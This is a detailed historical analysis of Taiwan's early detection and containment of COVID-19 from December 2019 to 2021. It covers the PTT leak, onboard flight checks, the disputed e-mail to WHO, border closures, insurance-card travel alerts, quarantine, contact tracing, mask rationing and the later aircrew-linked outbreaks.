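At about 2 a.m. on 31 December, a user called "nomorepipe" posted the leaked material on PTT, one of Taiwan's largest online forums. The Taiwanese news site UDN (2020) traced the account to the sister of a urologist in Taichung. Her post included the Wuhan notice, Li's messages and the laboratory report. She reminded readers that SARS had also begun at the end of a year, and she thought the disease could easily spread between people because the market was crowded and stood opposite a railway station.

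About an hour later, a doctor at Taiwan CDC shared the post in a chat group, where the agency's deputy head and spokesman, Lo Yi-chun, read it. Lo told reporters in April 2020 that the word "SARS" had alarmed him. The laboratory report had no date or official stamp, which Lo took as a sign that a doctor had passed it on after receiving the result, according to the Taipei Times. The messages looked like a leak from a private chat among medical staff. The post also included a chest scan, and Lo said in CNA's *How an online post forewarned Taiwan about COVID-19* (2020) that he was "pretty sure the reports were legit".

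Lo was less sure about the cause. In TIME's *Taiwan Says It Tried to Warn the World About Coronavirus* (2020), he recalled suspecting something new and said the images could not prove that the laboratory had identified the right pathogen. The virus did turn out to be new, a relative of the one that causes SARS.

Accounts of that morning differ. The Taipei Times reported that Lo often woke at about 5 a.m. to look at reports, while CNA, covering the same press conference, wrote that he could not sleep and was scrolling through his phone. Another official, Chuang Jen-hsiang, said Lo was still awake and alerted the group soon after 5 a.m. TIME reported that an alert from the agency's media monitoring unit woke him at 6:30. All these accounts date from at least three months later.

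Accounts differ on how the agency found the post, which matters more than the exact hour. Chuang described a doctor who happened to be browsing PTT in the middle of the night. *運用新媒體進行 COVID-19 疫情相關衛教及溝通* (魏, 戴 and colleagues, 2022), written by staff in Taiwan CDC's public relations office, instead credits the monitoring of social media. Chuang's version leaves more to luck, but SARS may still have played a part, because the doctor was one of the agency's medical officers, a group that Taiwan enlarged after 2003, and knew which colleagues would want to see the post.

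### Queries, replies and a press conference

Taiwan CDC contacted its Chinese counterpart at 8 a.m., according to *In early dawn, Taiwan CDC learned from online sources* (Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare, 2019). The agency e-mailed WHO at about noon. The Wuhan health commission made its first public statement at around 1:30 p.m., reporting 27 cases of pneumonia, seven of them serious, and saying it had found no clear sign that the disease spread between people.

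The Chinese agency replied in the evening with the Wuhan statement and added that experts had gone to the city to investigate. WHO replied briefly that it had forwarded Taiwan's information to expert colleagues. Taiwan had lacked both channels during SARS. Through them it now got a same-day reply from Beijing and an acknowledgement from WHO, but almost no information that was not already public.

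At a 6 p.m. press conference, Taiwan CDC announced that inspectors would board all 12 weekly direct flights from Wuhan and check passengers before they left the plane. The agency's head, Chou Jih-haw, described the checks as routine. The Taipei Times reported the agency's view that the outbreak was not known to resemble SARS, although laboratory tests were still needed. Lo said SARS was unlikely "if the health commission's information is accurate."

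Chou also asked the public to ignore unverifiable news and not to forward it, although the agency's own first warning had come from a forwarded, unverified post. The agency warned that spreading false information about an epidemic could bring a fine of up to NT$3 million (about US$100,000).

### What the flight checks could find

Taiwan CDC already had staff at airports and ports who checked arrivals for fever and inspected aircraft and ships. A Taiwan CDC briefing of 15 January 2020 explains what they added for flights from Wuhan. Inspectors went on board, checked passengers and crew for fever, and asked anyone with symptoms about visits to markets. They sent a passenger to hospital for either of two reasons:

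- a fever of at least 38°C together with respiratory symptoms; or
- a cough together with difficulty breathing or signs of pneumonia.

The passenger also had to have been in Wuhan during the 14 days before falling ill. Other people with symptoms received a written notice and instructions to see a doctor within 24 hours, and local health departments followed up.

The running totals come from the Taipei Times for 4 January, Taiwan CDC (2020) for 5 January, Taiwan CDC's *In response to pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan, China and related test results* (2020) for 9 January, and Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare (2020) for 16 January:

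| Up to | Flights | Passengers and crew | People with symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 7 | 633 | 6 |
| 5 January | 8 | 747 | 8 |
| 9 January | 14 | 1,317 | 10 |
| 16 January | 26 | 2,845 | 13 |

Most of those with symptoms had a mild illness. Of the eight people found by 5 January, two had flu, one had a cold and one had bronchitis.

The inspectors who boarded planes could miss a passenger still incubating the new coronavirus. By 9 January doctors had reported three patients with fever, pneumonia and recent travel to Wuhan. One of them, who later tested positive for flu, had shown no symptoms when inspectors boarded the plane. The inspectors also met only direct flights, so people who travelled from Wuhan through another city went through the ordinary fever checks at the airport.

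### From a mystery illness to a notifiable disease

On 2 January Taiwan CDC held its first expert meeting on the outbreak and set up a response team. It asked doctors to report suspected cases in people who had been to Wuhan. The experts told hospital staff to follow standard precautions and to wear N95 masks, which filter out small particles, for procedures such as inserting a breathing tube. Travellers who fell ill within ten days of returning were to call the 1922 hotline and put on a mask, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare, in *Holding the 1st Meeting on "Emergency response measures to pneumonia* (2020). They were also to tell the doctor about their travel, occupation, contacts and any cluster of illness around them.

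The cabinet became involved within days. The premier, Su Tseng-chang, ordered stronger border checks before the Lunar New Year holiday, when many people would travel between Taiwan and China. He told the health ministry to open an emergency center if it needed one, according to Lin's *Premier Su orders disease prevention intensification*.

On 4 January Chuang reported that China had ruled out flu, bird flu and adenovirus, but not a new virus such as a coronavirus. Chinese data showed 44 patients, 11 of them in critical condition, and no apparent spread between people. Taiwan CDC still wanted to know the source of the infection, how it spread, and whether there were outbreaks in the community. Chou had already said that the agency would ask to send specialists to Wuhan if China did not provide timely updates.

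China told Taiwan CDC on 9 January that the cause appeared to be a new coronavirus and that 15 patients had tested positive. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had already sequenced the genome by 2 January, and a commercial company may have done so on 26 December, according to the Congressional Research Service. A team in Shanghai published a sequence on 11 January.

On 15 January, six days before it confirmed its first case, Taiwan made the disease notifiable by placing it in Category 5, the category for new diseases. In 2003, Taiwan had listed SARS only after the disease was already in the island's hospitals.

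### The visit to Wuhan

Two Taiwanese doctors, Chuang Yin-ching and Hung Min-nan, visited Wuhan from 13 to 15 January with one of the first outside teams, which also included experts from Hong Kong and Macau. Chuang was a commander in Taiwan's hospital network for infectious diseases, and Hung was a medical officer at Taiwan CDC. They toured a hospital and its negative-pressure ward.

Officials in Wuhan reported no new cases during the visit, which coincided with a Communist Party meeting. Chuang Yin-ching told TIME that he suspected them of "trying to hide something", because they gave unclear answers each time the visitors asked whether the disease spread between people. Eventually one official admitted that the confirmed cases included two family clusters. In one, a husband and his physically disabled wife were both ill. The wife could not have gone to the market, so Chuang concluded that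 her husband had infected her.

This was the best evidence of human-to-human transmission Taiwan had so far. Chuang drew a stronger conclusion from it than his government put in writing. In its account of his 16 January press conference with Hung, the ministry wrote only that limited spread between people in Wuhan "cannot be ruled out". It cited patients in Thailand and Japan who had fallen ill without visiting the market, and did not mention the family clusters. Taiwan CDC raised its travel notice for Wuhan to the second of three levels, which advised travellers to take precautions.

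On the day the experts went home, Wuhan's health authorities also acknowledged that limited spread between people was possible. On 14 January a WHO epidemiologist warned of possible "limited" transmission between people, but later that day WHO repeated that there was no clear evidence of it.

Taiwan CDC told TIME that it had sent a "brief summary" of the visit to "like-minded countries", but would not name them. It is therefore hard to know whether any other government learned of the family clusters from Taiwan in time to use the information.

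### The command center and the first case

By 20 January, Thailand, Japan and South Korea had found infected travellers from Wuhan. Taiwan CDC concluded that the virus was spreading in the community in China and proposed a CECC. The cabinet approved it that afternoon, according to the Taipei Times. The same day, Chinese authorities publicly confirmed that the disease spread from person to person.

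The center opened at Level 3, the lowest of three levels, with Chou as commander. Vice Premier Chen Chi-mai told every government agency to support the health ministry (Taiwan CDC, 2020). Experts advised the center to extend mandatory reporting from pneumonia patients who had been in Wuhan to those who had been anywhere in China, and to count the isolation wards available before the holiday.

Other preparations were uneven. Taiwanese airlines and five from Hong Kong and Macau were already playing health announcements on board, while most mainland airlines were waiting for instructions from their headquarters. Chou said that 44 million surgical and 1.9 million N95 masks were more than enough to meet demand, but within weeks the government was rationing masks.

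Taiwan confirmed its first case on 21 January, three weeks after the flight checks began. The patient, a woman of about 50 who had been teaching in Wuhan, was caught by the checks on arrival. In the title of its announcement, listed in *Press Releases* (2020), Taiwan CDC credited "onboard quarantine" with finding her. The United States announced its first case the same day, in a patient who had returned from Wuhan six days earlier.

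The success depended on the passenger having symptoms during the flight. No one can know how many infected people had already entered Taiwan. All nine patients reported by 16 January tested negative for the new virus, but doctors were looking only for people with pneumonia and fever who had travelled to Wuhan, so they would have missed anyone with a mild infection.

### The dispute over the e-mail to WHO

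The e-mail that Taiwan CDC sent on 31 December drew little attention until March 2020. That month Vice President Chen Chien-jen, the epidemiologist who had proposed the permanent command center as health minister, told the Financial Times that WHO had failed to pass on Taiwan's warning that the disease could spread between people. The US State Department repeated the charge, and President Donald Trump, who suspended funding for WHO in April, later cited the e-mail. WHO denied receiving such a warning. Taiwan published the text of the e-mail on 11 April.

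The short e-mail cited news reports of at least seven "atypical pneumonia" cases in Wuhan. It said that the local health authorities believed the disease was not SARS, that samples were still under examination, and that "cases have been isolated for treatment". It ended by requesting information. The Hindu printed the full wording, which does not mention human-to-human transmission.

Taiwan CDC's *The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO to possible danger* (2020) argues that "atypical pneumonia" commonly means SARS in China, and that health professionals could tell from the e-mail's wording that the disease might well spread between people. Officials conceded that they could not have stated this outright, because Taiwan had no cases of its own. The foreign ministry went further, telling TIME that doctors would not have needed to isolate the patients if the disease were not infectious.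 Health experts TIME consulted disagreed about how to read the message. Some said that doctors assume atypical pneumonia is communicable, while others considered isolation a sensible precaution with any unknown pathogen.

Two details weaken Taiwan's reading. The e-mail included the Wuhan authorities' belief that the disease was not SARS, which undercuts the hint in "atypical pneumonia". In the press report of his remarks in early January, Chou described the message as relaying information to WHO, which would then tell Taiwan about any recommended measures, and did not describe it as a warning about contagion.

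WHO also knew most of this from other sources. A user of ProMED, an online service that tracks outbreaks, had posted a translated Chinese news report about the leaked Wuhan notices. WHO's headquarters saw it on 31 December and told its office in China to ask the government to verify it. A regional bloc's health authority and another country also asked WHO about the outbreak that day. On 5 January WHO published a notice saying that all the patients in Wuhan were in isolation. If isolation implied contagion, every government could have inferred it from that notice.

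WHO and Taiwan also disagree slightly about when the e-mail was sent. WHO's spokesman said it arrived only after Wuhan's announcement at around 1:30 p.m., whereas Chuang Jen-hsiang said that Taiwan sent it at noon. The e-mail mentions seven cases, as Li's messages did, rather than the 27 in the announcement, which suggests that Taiwan wrote it beforehand. If Taiwan did send it at noon, it preceded the ProMED post by about an hour. Taiwan did well to detect the outbreak that early, but the lead was too short to have changed the outbreak's course.

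Taiwan has a better case about what WHO did next. Taiwan News reported an official's complaint that WHO never published Taiwan's information on its internal website, where other governments could have seen it. WHO then repeated for nearly three weeks that it had no clear evidence of spread between people. François Godement of the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, told TIME that a franker message would have made "a hell of a difference", because French medical authorities relied on WHO's statements. But much of the missing evidence was in China. Wuhan's authorities had not told WHO that medical workers were already infected in late December.

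*How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, similarly concluded that the international alert system was too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus. It found that WHO kept warning of possible human-to-human transmission while also reporting a lack of definitive evidence, until its regional office announced limited transmission on 19 January. It also found that most countries still did not respond adequately after WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. It is therefore doubtful that many governments would have acted on a four-sentence e-mail a month earlier.

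### Whether Taiwan assumed the worst

In its statement of 11 April 2020, Taiwan CDC defended the e-mail and also wrote that Taiwan had tightened its borders on 31 December 2019 because it assumed the disease was spreading between people. Officials were publicly arguing with WHO at the time of the statement, and what they had said and done in January only partly supports this claim.

Officials clearly took seriously the possibility that passengers might infect others, since that was the best reason to board their flights. But they told the public that SARS was unlikely if Wuhan's information was accurate, sent people with mild symptoms home, and did not quarantine the other passengers. For the first two weeks they kept advising travellers to avoid livestock markets and wild animals. Lo later gave a more believable description of their state of mind when he told TIME that he and his colleagues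 had been "fifty percent trusting" of the official line, because they thought WHO must have checked it.

The official record also contains an anachronism. *CECC held a press conference and announced its latest understanding on developments* (2019), an entry in the health ministry's online timeline, attributes the press conference of 31 December to the CECC, which did not exist until 20 January.

Officials could act on information they only half trusted because the first steps took little effort. Checking twelve flights a week, with about 100 people on each, added modest work for inspectors already at the airport. Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare, in *Holding a press conference to provide COVID-19 updates* (2019), described the checks as following standard operating procedure, so nobody had to pass a law or set up a new body first. The notice to doctors needed only a mailing. If the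 outbreak had proved harmless, Taiwan CDC could have stopped both the checks and the notices within a day, and the main harm would have been some passenger delays.

Officials therefore only had to see enough of a chance that the PTT post was true to justify a few hours of inspectors' time. More disruptive measures would have required more confidence, and Taiwan took them later, as the evidence grew. It suspended flights to Wuhan on 23 January, the day China locked the city down.

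The experience of SARS plausibly made a difference during these three weeks. In 2003 the health department had to improvise much of its response. By 2019 it had procedures for acting on a suspicion, and officials who remembered the harm that delay had done. The command center contributed little, since it opened only a day before the first case. Until then, Taiwan CDC handled the outbreak with its ordinary staff and powers.

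### Exclusion from WHO as an advantage

Lo gave TIME another explanation for Taiwan's speed. Because Taiwan was not a member of WHO, he said, officials "kept thinking, well, we must have missed important information", so they searched social media themselves instead of relying on the goodwill of others. His view deserves some weight because it was awkward for his own government, which was campaigning for admission to WHO by arguing that exclusion endangered public health. Lo added that Taiwan still needed WHO.

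Hong Kong's early response gives reason to doubt that Taiwan acted quickly because it was excluded from WHO. The Independent Panel noted that both governments had announced plans to screen travellers by 1 January. Hong Kong takes part in WHO through China, but like Taiwan it had been through a severe SARS epidemic and had close travel links with the mainland. Taiwan had also reacted quickly to the new flu virus of 2009, when its relations with WHO were better.

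Exclusion from WHO may have strengthened a habit that Taiwan already had, but officials still relied on WHO's judgement, as Lo's own "fifty percent" shows. Exclusion also meant that they had to send two doctors to ask in person before they learned about the family clusters.

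## How Taiwan contained the virus in 2020

On 22 January 2020, the day after it confirmed its first case, Taiwan cancelled the entry permits of 459 tourists from Wuhan and capped the price of face masks. Wang, Ng and Brook (2020), in *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan*, counted at least 124 actions by the Central Epidemic Command Center (CECC) in the five weeks to 24 February and listed them by date.

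The number of measures reflects the pace of the response better than its effect, because the list includes repeated extensions of the same ban on package tours, several changes to mask prices, and a police inquiry into a rumour about toilet paper. The measures most likely to have stopped infections were border closures, the sharing of travel records with clinics, quarantine, contact tracing and perhaps masks.

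### Closing the border in stages

Taiwan began with the places where it knew the virus was spreading. Wang and colleagues list the dates up to February, and *Experiences of foreign residents during COVID-19 pandemic in Taiwan* gives the last date.

| Date in 2020 | New restriction |
|---|---|
| 23 January | No entry for residents of Wuhan |
| 6 February | No entry for Chinese nationals, with few exceptions, or for international cruise ships |
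| 7 February | No entry for foreigners who had been in China, Hong Kong or Macau in the past 14 days |
| 10 February | No passenger flights to China, except to five airports |
| 11 February | No entry for most residents of Hong Kong and Macau |
| 25 February | 14 days of home quarantine for foreigners arriving from South Korea |
| 19 March | No entry for foreigners without a residence certificate or special permit |

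These bans reduced the number of infected people who arrived, but they did not apply to Taiwan's citizens, about 404,000 of whom worked in China. Returning citizens had to quarantine instead. In late January, this rule applied to arrivals from Hubei, the province around Wuhan. By 7 February, it applied to residents returning from anywhere in mainland China, according to *A pre-symptomatic incubation model for precision strategies of screening, quarantine, and isolation*. From 21 March, it applied to all arrivals.

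The border had two notable gaps. On 31 January passengers from the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship that later had a large outbreak, went ashore at the port of Keelung. The government published 50 places they might have visited and asked the passengers' contacts to watch for symptoms. In a later presentation, Wang (2020) said the government also sent text alerts to people who had been in the same areas. In the 14 days after the visit, nobody in Taiwan tested positive as a result of it.

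The second, more serious gap was in guarding against cases from outside China. Taiwan had shut out most visitors from China by early February, but on 23 February it gave Italy only its lowest travel alert. In March, students and other citizens came home infected, mainly from Europe and North America. This wave had 280 cases, 257 of them imported (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2021, *Effectiveness of Epidemic Preventive Policies and Hospital Strategies in Combating COVID-19 Outbreak*). Wang and colleagues write that Taiwan had been on constant alert for epidemics from China ever since SARS. That alertness helped in January, but it may have made officials slower to worry about other places.

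### Travel history on the insurance card

During the SARS epidemic in 2003, hospitals depended on patients to tell them where they had been. Taiwan's residents show a National Health Insurance card with a chip when they see a doctor, and since 2015 doctors have been able to look up a patient's recent diagnoses, tests and drugs in an online system called MediCloud. On 27 January 2020, the insurer and the National Immigration Agency added each patient's travel history for the past 14 days. When a clinic opened the record of someone who had been in an affected area, the system displayed an alert, so staff could protect themselves and consider a test before the patient had spent long in a crowded waiting room.

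Wang and colleagues report that the agencies made the link in a single day. Lo, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread*, some of whom worked for the agencies involved, describe it as taking a few days. The agencies then extended it:

- On 30 January it covered travel to China, Hong Kong and Macau.
- On 16 February it went back 30 days and also covered Singapore and Thailand.
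- On 18 February the government announced that every hospital, clinic and pharmacy would have access.

Lo and colleagues credit the alerts with helping to prevent hospital outbreaks, but they do not compare hospitals that had the alerts with hospitals that lacked them. The alerts also could not flag anyone infected inside Taiwan, as the woman who brought SARS to Hoping Hospital had been.

On 12 February, Taiwan CDC decided to also use the insurance records to look for people with severe flu-like illness who had tested negative for flu, and for people whose pneumonia had not responded to treatment. It found 113 and tested them for the new virus. One man tested positive on 15 February and died that evening. Tests of his family found three more infections, including one in a brother with no symptoms. *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* (Lin,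 Braund and colleagues, 2020) reports that investigators eventually traced the man's infection to a passenger who had returned from China. The search showed that the virus had spread unnoticed, though apparently not far.

Some lawyers worried about the link between databases. The Communicable Disease Control Act allows "other necessary measures", but Lin, Wu and Wu doubted that this phrase covered merging national databases. They also objected that people were not notified and could not appeal. Lin, Braund and colleagues, who include the head of Taiwan CDC, replied in effect that data flowed only from other departments to the insurer, and only for epidemic control. They added that nobody outside the health system could see medical records. That would keep the police out of people's medical files, but it does not address notice or appeal.

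In August 2022, Taiwan's Constitutional Court ruled on researchers' use of the insurance database, whose records the travel alerts had also relied on. It accepted that such research could go ahead without each patient's consent, but found that the law lacked independent supervision, clear rules on storing and sharing the data, and a right to opt out. It gave the government three years to fix this.

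### One traveller's 14 days

Taiwan first managed traveller quarantine with paper forms. Airport staff had to pick out the people who needed quarantine from about 70,000 arrivals a day. Health officers typed up the forms and sent them through several layers of government to the village chief, often with a wrong address or phone number. In mid-February an online system replaced the forms. Lo and colleagues say it took two weeks from first ideas to launch, while Wang and colleagues say 72 hours.

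A Taiwanese student flying home from London in April 2020 would scan a QR code before boarding and fill in an online form with her health, recent travel and phone number. After landing, she would receive her quarantine notice by text message and walk past an infrared camera of the kind Taiwan installed for SARS. If she had symptoms, staff would test her at the airport and send her to hospital, where she would need two negative results 24 hours apart before she could go home to quarantine.

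Travelers who felt well on arrival could leave the airport at once, but they had to take a special quarantine taxi instead of a bus or train. Their details were supposed to reach a local official within an hour or two, and the official then checked that they had reached their place of quarantine. If a traveler did not answer, the official tried other numbers and addresses and might go to the door.

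People in quarantine stayed home for 14 days, received no visitors, took their temperature twice a day and wore a mask around their family. An official phoned them every day and could arrange meals and rubbish collection. They could also report their health through LINE, a popular messaging app.

Meanwhile the telephone company tracks which base stations her phone connects to. If the phone seems to leave the area, she and the officials receive a text message, and the police may visit. *Mobile Health Apps That Help With COVID-19 Management* describes this base-station system as accurate to about 300 metres, although some accounts say that Taiwan used GPS. The lower accuracy makes the system less intrusive than GPS, but it can miss a trip to the corner shop. It can also miss a person who leaves the phone at home, which is one reason to keep making the calls.

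The student can claim about US$33 for each day in quarantine, according to *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts*. She can be fined if she breaks the rules. In early February, officials fined one couple NT$300,000 (about US$10,000) for breaking home quarantine. If she has no symptoms after 14 days, she can leave quarantine.

Travellers could leave quarantine without a negative test, which was a weakness. On 30 December 2020 a man from India completed his quarantine in a Taiwanese hotel without feeling ill. His employer paid for a test, and Taiwan CDC (2020) announced the next day that he was positive.

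Most people seem to have complied with quarantine. Officials penalised 720 of 175,720 people, about 0.4 percent, though this counts only the violations they caught. Better evidence for quarantine comes from the 588 imported cases Taiwan had found by the end of November, of which 232 tested positive on arrival and 207 during home quarantine.

Quarantining travellers was one of the most useful measures in 2020, but it had achieved very little in 2003, when it found no SARS cases. This is partly because different amounts of each virus were circulating abroad, and partly because people can pass on COVID-19 before they feel ill. Infected travellers could walk past the fever camera and infect their families the next day.

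### Tracing contacts

When a test came back positive, teams from Taiwan CDC and local health departments interviewed the patient and listed everyone the patient might have infected. According to *Reopening safely*, they compared the answers with insurance and travel records. With the patient's verbal consent, they could also consult security cameras, phone location records and social media posts. They usually finished the first round of tracing within ten hours.

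*Contact Tracing Assessment of COVID-19 Transmission Dynamics in Taiwan* (Cheng, Jian and colleagues, 2020) used these records to study when patients infect others. It followed the close contacts of Taiwan's first 100 patients, confirmed between 15 January and 18 March. A close contact was usually someone who had spent more than 15 minutes face to face with a patient without proper protection. In hospitals, coming within two metres for any length of time was enough. Every close contact had to quarantine at home for 14 days.

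| Type of contact | People followed | Infected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same household | 151 | 10 | 6.6% |
| Other family | 76 | 5 | 6.6% |
| Health care | 698 | 6 | 0.9% |
| Friends, fellow passengers and others | 1,836 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Total | 2,761 | 22 | 0.8% |

All 22 infected contacts had first met the patient before the sixth day of the patient's illness. None of the 852 people whose first contact came later caught the virus. Two of the 22 had met the patient only before symptoms began. SARS, by contrast, carried little risk of infection until after the fifth day of illness. The early spread of COVID-19 reduces the risk to hospitals, which often receive patients late, but it also means that contact tracers may arrive after most infections have occurred. Cheng and colleagues concluded that finding and isolating sick people might not be enough to contain the virus.

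The study probably understates early transmission, because the investigators did not trace everyone patients had met before falling ill. Contacts outside households and hospitals were tested only if they developed symptoms, so the study may also have missed some mild infections. Early contact is also hard to separate from close contact, because the people who meet a patient first are usually family.

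### Making and rationing masks

Shortages of masks had caused panic in 2003. On 22 January 2020 the economics ministry said that factories could make 2.44 million masks a day, well above a demand of 1.3 million. Demand soon overtook supply, and the stockpile of 44 million surgical masks amounted to fewer than two per person. The government took control of the supply step by step:

1. On 24 January it banned exports of surgical masks.
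2. On 31 January it began to requisition masks from domestic factories.
3. On 2 February it was installing 60 new machines, each able to make 100,000 masks a day, and sending soldiers to work on production lines. A project of this size normally took four to six months, and the plan was to finish in one.
4. On 6 February it began to ration masks by insurance card.

An adult could buy two masks a week for NT$5 each, or about US$0.17. People with odd card numbers could buy on three days, people with even numbers on three others, and everyone on Sunday. Pharmacies were already connected to the insurer's network, so they could see whether a customer had used up the ration. Postal workers delivered the masks, and engineers working with the digital minister built an app that showed which pharmacies had them in stock.

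The ration capped how many masks each person could buy, and at first Taiwan did not have enough for everyone to buy their full ration. About 6,500 pharmacies and health centers each received 200 adult masks a day, enough for about 4.6 million of Taiwan's 23.6 million people each week. Production then rose to about 10 million masks a day by late February, according to *The Effect of a Name-Based Mask Rationing Plan in Taiwan*. On 12 March the weekly ration for adults rose to three masks and online orders began, according to *Strategies for supplying face masks to the population of Taiwan*. From 1 June people could buy more than their ration.

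The Taiwan CDC initially advised that healthy people needed a mask only in hospitals and crowded indoor spaces. Many wore one anyway, a habit that had spread after SARS. The mask rationing system seems to have been most useful for keeping hospitals supplied and limiting hoarding. Lin, Wu and Wu point out that it made little provision for people in rural areas, who had fewer places to buy masks.

### Which measures made the difference

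Taiwan introduced so many measures at once that nobody can work out their separate effects from the case counts. Ng, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tried to separate them with a model in *Comparison of Estimated Effectiveness of Case-Based and Population-Based Interventions*. They compared case-based measures, which deal with patients and their contacts (testing, isolation, tracing and quarantine), with population-based measures, which apply to everyone (such as masks, hygiene and distancing).

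Ng and colleagues estimated the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each patient infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. They assumed that R would have been 2.5 without any measures. From data on 158 patients, they estimated how long people took to fall ill and how long after falling ill they entered isolation, which was five days on average. They then simulated chains of infection. They drew a random date for each potential infection and counted it only if the person passing on the virus was not yet in isolation or quarantine on that date.

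This gave the effect of case-based measures. To estimate the effect of population-based measures, the researchers varied the underlying transmission rate until the simulated clusters matched the sizes of Taiwan's real ones.

| Measures in force | Estimated R | New cases a day after 60 days, starting from 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Case-based only | 1.53 | 37,631 |
| Population-based only | 1.30 | 481 |
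| Both | 0.85 | 1.7 |

Neither group of measures was enough by itself. Even good contact tracing came too late to prevent many infections, because 55 percent of transmission took place before the infecting patient had symptoms. Among the case-based measures, quarantine of contacts helped most, but shortening it from 14 days to seven raised R only from 1.53 to 1.61.

The result depends heavily on assumptions. Nobody could observe what R would have been without the measures. The model also assumed that Taiwan detected 95 percent of cases and 90 percent of their contacts. Anything else that slowed the virus, including chance, would count as an effect of population-based measures. Flu data offer some independent support, since flu's reproduction number fell by 47 percent in the month after Taiwan's first COVID-19 case, about as much as the model implies. But the study treats masks, hygiene and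 distancing together, so it cannot show how much the mask system contributed. Some of the distancing was voluntary. Cheng and colleagues note that people began to move around less before officials gave any general advice to do so.

Neither study measured the effect of border control, but the model suggests why it mattered. When R is below 1, each infected arrival who gets past border control starts a chain of infections that eventually dies out. The average chain, including the first person, has 1/(1 − R) people, or between six and seven at an R of 0.85. Ng and colleagues also used this formula to estimate R from the size of the real clusters and got a lower value of 0.62, which means an average of two to three people per chain. Ten times as many infected arrivals would have produced about ten times as many local cases, as long as the tracers could keep up. Too many arrivals would have overwhelmed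 the tracers and raised R.

### The count for 2020

On 31 December 2020 Taiwan CDC reported a total of 799 confirmed cases and seven deaths. Of those infected, 704 had caught the virus abroad and 56 in Taiwan. Another 36 were crew members of the Panshi, a navy ship that had been on a training voyage. Two caught it on an aircraft, and one case had no known source. Taiwan had recorded all seven deaths by May.

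Taiwan went 253 days without a local case, which *The world's longest COVID-19 free streak is over* (Ellis, Wu and Wang, 2020) described as a world record. The streak ended on 22 December. According to the Taipei Times, the new patient was a close contact of a New Zealand pilot for the Taiwanese airline EVA Air. The pilot was also thought to have infected two colleagues on a flight to the United States, during which he reportedly coughed without a mask.

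Taiwan may have found few cases because it did few tests. Tan and colleagues counted 119,405 tests by 20 December, or about 5,000 per million people. Taiwan mostly tested people with symptoms, relevant travel or known contacts. The case of the man who died on 15 February shows that such rules could miss a chain of infection.

Yet Taiwan probably did not miss a large epidemic. It did about 156 tests for every case it found, mostly on the people most likely to have the virus. If COVID-19 had been widespread, many more of those tests would have been positive. *How Taiwan, a non-WHO member, takes actions in response to COVID-19* explains that from April doctors also had to report and test patients with pneumonia. A hidden outbreak would therefore probably have shown up in hospitals within weeks. Small chains of infection that died out without making anyone seriously ill could have escaped notice.

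### Old powers and improvised tools

Much of what Taiwan did in 2020 rested on the reforms after SARS, but several of its best-known tools were new.

| Measure | In place before 2020 | Added in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Legal power to quarantine travellers and contacts; fever cameras at airports | Online entry form; phone tracking; a shared database for local officials |
| Travel alerts in clinics | Insurance cards and MediCloud | Link to immigration records |
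| Masks | Stockpiles; legal power to requisition goods | Rationing by card; 60 new machines |
| Command | The CECC and its permanent facility | A special law with wider powers |

Taiwan built most of its health insurance system's digital tools after 2003, but Lo and colleagues explain that they were meant to make care more convenient and to prevent misuse of services and drugs. A country that had only read about SARS could copy Taiwan's epidemic law much more easily than it could set up a single insurer with a record for almost every resident.

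The new tools and powers attracted most of the legal criticism. In February 2020 the legislature passed a special COVID-19 law, whose Article 7 allows the CECC's commander to take whatever measures are necessary to control the epidemic. Lin, Wu and Wu called this a "broad and unlimited delegation" of power. They gave two examples of measures that in their view had no legal basis:

- **Publishing names.** The CECC decided to name people in quarantine who had made unnecessary trips to high-risk countries, and to deny them compensation. The Taipei city government had already published the names of three people it could not find.
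- **Restricting travel abroad.** The government barred medical staff from travelling to some destinations and restricted trips by teachers and students. The Immigration Act allows such limits for people involved in national security, which these groups were not.

The Taiwan Association for Human Rights urged people to resist "blank-cheque authorisation", and some legislators proposed stricter limits on the commander. The government had, however, gone through the legislature. The opposition wanted President Tsai Ing-wen to issue emergency decrees under the constitution, but she declined because the special law was sufficient. Taiwan also avoided a general lockdown, which Lin, Wu and Wu attribute partly to memories of martial law. In a mid-February poll of 1,079 people, more than 80 percent approved of the health minister's handling of the crisis.

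Taiwan's post-SARS law clearly authorises quarantine, but Lin, Wu and Wu found it debatable whether collecting phone data counted as one of the law's "necessary measures". A speaker defending the government's phone tracking argued, in a transcript published by the online archive SayIt, that the legislature had "pre-approved" cooperation with telephone companies after SARS, but this doubt makes the argument only partly convincing.

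After three years of the quarantine system, Shin-Rou Lin similarly concluded in *Review and Reform of the Legal Framework of Isolation and Quarantine* that health officials had stretched the law's general clauses and weakened the principle that restrictions should be proportionate. The courts still followed the 2011 ruling on Hoping Hospital and did not require immediate review by a judge.

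## The outbreaks of 2021 and 2022 and the final death toll

Taiwan kept the virus out in 2020 mainly by quarantining almost all arrivals for 14 days. Airline crews were the main exception. When the EVA Air pilot brought in the virus that December, pilots had to quarantine for only three days and needed a test only if they had symptoms, according to Fortune (2021). Taiwan contained that cluster and another of about 20 cases linked to a hospital in Taoyuan in January 2021. A third cluster, in April, was much bigger.

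### The aircrew rule and the Wanhua outbreak

The Federal, an Indian news site that drew on BBC reporting, wrote that the government cut quarantine for unvaccinated pilots from 14 days to five and then to three. A three-day rule had already applied in December, so the government had presumably tightened it after the EVA Air case and then relaxed it again. The last version became known as "3+11", for three days of quarantine and 11 of self-monitoring.

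On 20 April 2021 two China Airlines cargo pilots tested positive while in quarantine at a Novotel near the airport, and nine more soon tested positive too, Fortune reported. The hotel had broken the rules on housing people in quarantine, according to TIME. In May the Alpha variant, which is more contagious than the original virus, began to spread quickly in Wanhua, a crowded Taipei district where customers sat in teahouses without masks.

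The opposition Kuomintang blamed the Wanhua outbreak on the aircrew rule and on the health minister, Chen Shih-chung, who by then commanded the CECC. In a July 2022 editorial, the Taipei Times replied that virus genomes from the pilots and from Wanhua did not match and that infected pilots had not crossed paths with the Wanhua patients, evidence it called "ironclad".

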